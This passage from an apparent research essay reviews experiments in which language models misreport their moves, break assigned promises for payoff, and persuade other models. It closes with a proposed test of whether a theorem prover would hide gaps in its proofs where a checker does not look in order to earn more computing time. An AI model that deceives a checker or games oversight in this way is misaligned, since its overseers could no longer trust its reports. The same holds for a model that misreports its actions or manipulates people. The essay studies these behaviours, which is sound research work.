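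All 18 models misreported their choice at least some of the time. To see whether they did so because it could help them, Taylor and Bergen changed one thing at a time, with 144 trials per model in each version:

- When every outcome was worth zero points, 11 of the 18 models misreported significantly less often.
- When the other player had already chosen, so that a message could no longer affect anything, 11 models misreported less often.
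- When the prompt included the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong", eight models misreported less often. GPT-4 Turbo stopped completely, but Llama 3 70B kept misreporting at a fairly high rate.
- When both players could get their best result by cooperating, only four models misreported significantly less often. Part of the reason may be caution. In 244 trials of this version, a model announced the cooperative option and then took the safe one, and it did the reverse in only 66.

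The highest rate of misreporting in the main game was about 50 percent. At that rate, a rational opponent learns nothing from the message, as in equilibrium. A model that misreported 90 percent of the time would reveal its choice to anyone who noticed the habit. Taylor and Bergen say they would need much stronger evidence to conclude that the models had reasoned this out.

Taylor and Bergen's comparison of related models is more relevant to a mathematics-only AI. Magistral is a version of Mistral Small with extra training in reasoning, and Qwen 3 30B comes with and without such training. In both cases, the reasoning version misreported substantially more in Matching Pennies, and its misreporting depended more on whether it could benefit. Training in reasoning typically relies heavily on mathematics and programming problems because a computer can check the answers. Practice on such problems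 may therefore have made these models more willing to deceive, or better at noticing when deception would help. But they did not know exactly how the versions differed in training, and they describe the evidence as correlational.

### Breaking a promise

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep their word when they could gain by breaking it. They used six standard games for groups of three to five players. In one, three players fish in a lake, each taking up to five fish, and the lake collapses if the total exceeds nine. If each has announced a catch of two, a player who takes five gets three extra fish and the lake survives. If each has announced three, taking one more leaves everybody with nothing.

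The researchers asked nine models what they would actually do under every possible combination of announcements. On average, the models broke their promise in 56.6 percent of cases. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, at 68 percent, and Qwen3-30B had by far the lowest, at 29 percent. The rate was 64 percent for GPT-5, 57 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent for DeepSeek-v3.2.

The models were readier to break a promise when nobody else suffered. Shi and colleagues counted how often they took each kind of opportunity when it arose:

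| Effect of breaking the promise | How often the models did it |
|---|---|
| The model gains and the group is no worse off | 73% |
| The model gains and the group loses | 38% |
| The group gains and the model doesn't | 28% |
| Neither the model nor the group gains | 19% |

The overall rate of 56.6 percent is hard to interpret because the models never made these promises. The prompt stated what the model had announced and gave it the goal of maximizing its final payout. A player who ignored the announcement and made the most profitable move would break many promises by chance.

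In one game, each player decides how many of five tokens to put into a shared pool, and keeping all of them always gives the highest payout. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B broke 83 percent of the promises assigned to them. A player who never contributed anything would also break 83 percent, because five of the six possible promises are to contribute something. By Sobel's definition, such a player hasn't sent a deceptive message, since it couldn't choose its message. The experiment shows that an assigned promise has little effect on a model told to maximize its payout.

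A low rate of broken promises doesn't necessarily mean that a model is honest. In a game where finding the best move takes some calculation, Qwen3-30B kept its promise in about 80 percent of all cases even though it could have gained by breaking it without hurting anyone. GPT-5 always broke its promise when it had such a chance in this game. Qwen3-30B may have failed to work out the better move.

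Shi and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.1, to review the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. In most cases, the reasoning showed little or no awareness that the model was breaking its word. They conclude that the models were mostly pursuing payoffs without reflection. But the models had been instructed to give only brief reasoning, so the lack of any mention of a promise is weak evidence that a model overlooked it.

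Messages can also help when the same players keep meeting. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), small models played ten-round games in pairs. When they could exchange a sentence before each round, both players chose the cooperative option 26 to 30 percentage points more often, and both earned more. Without messages, two of the four models switched their choice almost every round, even in a game where one option is always better. Some of the improvement may therefore come from steadier play rather than from strategic use of words.

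### Persuading another model

Cheng and You measured how far language models can move an opinion. The sender argued for a claim taken from one of four collections of human debates and arguments, and the receiver, a small model called Llama-3.1-8B, rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7. The table shows the average change:

| Sender | After one message | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
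| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

The stronger models persuaded more, especially when they could respond over several rounds. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

Training also made a small model more persuasive. Cheng and You rewarded Llama-3.2-3B each time it persuaded Llama-3.1-8B, and the smaller model's average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. The improvement partly carried over to receivers it hadn't trained with. Its gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 with Mistral-7B, but only from 0.80 to 0.86 with Qwen2.5-7B.

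The choice of receiver mattered more than the choice of sender. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points and Mistral-7B by 1.48, so a high score may reflect an easily persuaded receiver more than a skilled persuader. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to judge whether Llama's changes of opinion were reasonable, and found that most were, but they did not test persuasion on the people themselves.

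Cheng and You took their measure of success from Bayesian persuasion, but unlike the prosecutor, their senders never committed to a rule for what to reveal. Most often they cited evidence, appealed to credibility or stressed the importance of the issue. A model could learn to do all of this well by reading human arguments, without knowing any of the theory.

### The prosecutor's problem as an exercise

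Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, came closer to testing the theory itself. They told five models to be rational and self-interested and gave them 87 versions of bargaining and persuasion games, 62 of which had known theoretical solutions. Two reasoning models followed the theory closely. Their answers correlated with its predictions at 0.89 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1. The other three, ordinary chat models, had correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. These figures combine bargaining with persuasion, so they don't show how well the models did on persuasion alone.

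In the basic persuasion game, the sender in effect picks a number x between 0 and 1/2. The sender gets (1 + 2x)/3 and the receiver gets (1 − 2x)/3. These are the payoffs in the prosecutor's problem if a third of defendants are guilty and the test matches a fraction x of the innocent. The sender does best at x = 1/2, where it gets 2/3 and the receiver gets 0.

When the same side made the proposal in every round, o3 averaged 0.66 out of a possible 0.67 as the sender. The receiver accepted every time, even though it gained almost nothing. When the two sides took turns proposing, the side whose proposal succeeded averaged only 0.49. As the theory predicts, much of the prosecutor's advantage comes from setting the rule.

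### Reconciling the results

These experiments differ in what the models could gain, who was listening and what the prompt asked for:

| Experiment | What the prompt asked for | Could misleading the other side pay? | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasani Balyani and colleagues | A message, sometimes with a reminder of self-interest or honesty | No, because the receiver learned to correct for it | Added their bias to the truth |
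| Taylor and Bergen | A choice and a message | Yes, if the other player believed the message | Misreported up to about half the time |
| Shi and colleagues | The highest payout | Yes, if the others kept their promises | Broke 57% of assigned promises |
| Lin and colleagues | Rational, self-interested play | Yes, if the sender set the rule | Two of five models came close to the theory |

Prompting for self-interest can't explain the whole difference, because telling the models to maximize their payoff had almost no effect in the first experiment. Most of the results fit a simpler explanation, which is that without further guidance, the models tend to make the move that would be best if everyone took words at face value. Reporting the state plus the bias is the sender's best message if the receiver believes it. Breaking a promise benefits a player if the others keep theirs, and misreporting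 a choice works on an opponent who believes the report.

In Crawford's terms, this is one step of reasoning beyond the literal meaning, which falls short of equilibrium. This doesn't explain everything, because a model that always assumed its opponent was credulous would misreport its move in every trial of Matching Pennies, but misreporting occurred in at most half of them.

If this is right, the models in the bridge game did have an inclination to exaggerate, but not to play the equilibrium. Such a sender would do little harm to the receiver in that experiment but would mislead a credulous person in nearly every message.

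The models came close to equilibrium mainly when the prompt presented the game as a problem to solve, either by asking for rational play or by stating the number of ranges. A mathematics-only AI would treat everything as a problem to solve, so the gap between what it can do and what it tends to do might be narrower than in a language model, which has learned many other ways to respond to a request for a message.

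Training could also make models more or less likely to act on the theory. In Taylor and Bergen's comparison, models trained to reason misreported more, and training with Cheng and You's rewards made models more persuasive. None of these studies compared models with and without honesty training, so we don't know how much of the models' restraint such training explains.

### Testing a mathematics-only system

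A direct test would start by training three models of the same size and design, one on mathematics including game theory, one on mathematics without game theory, and one on mathematics and ordinary text. None would be trained to be honest, since that could hide the effects of the other training.

Researchers could test ability by giving each system games in formal notation with unfamiliar payoffs or probabilities, such as the version of the bridge game where expensive repairs are more common. If the system that had never seen game theory found the right boundary, it would have had to derive the strategy.

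To test whether a model is inclined to use the theory, researchers would have to avoid presenting a game at all. They could ask it to prove theorems too hard for it to prove completely, and tell it that a checker inspects only certain steps and that accepted proofs will bring it more computing time. A model that had begun to treat the checker as a receiver might place the gaps in its proofs where the checker wouldn't look. If the checker inspected half of the steps and gaps were equally likely in any step, about half of the gaps would fall in uninspected steps by chance. About 85 gaps would usually be enough to detect a model that put 65 percent of them in uninspected steps.

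The researchers could then use Taylor and Bergen's controls by telling the system that the checker had already decided, or that acceptance earned nothing, and seeing whether the gaps became evenly spread again. The checker should not learn from the system's earlier proofs, because a receiver that corrects for deception removes the reason to deceive.

The system should also not learn during the test. If researchers rewarded it for accepted proofs over thousands of attempts, it could learn by trial and error where gaps go unnoticed, as self-play programs learn to bluff. The test would then not show whether the system had drawn the strategy from mathematics it already knew. The effect of such rewards would be worth a separate experiment, since developers may well train a theorem prover this way.
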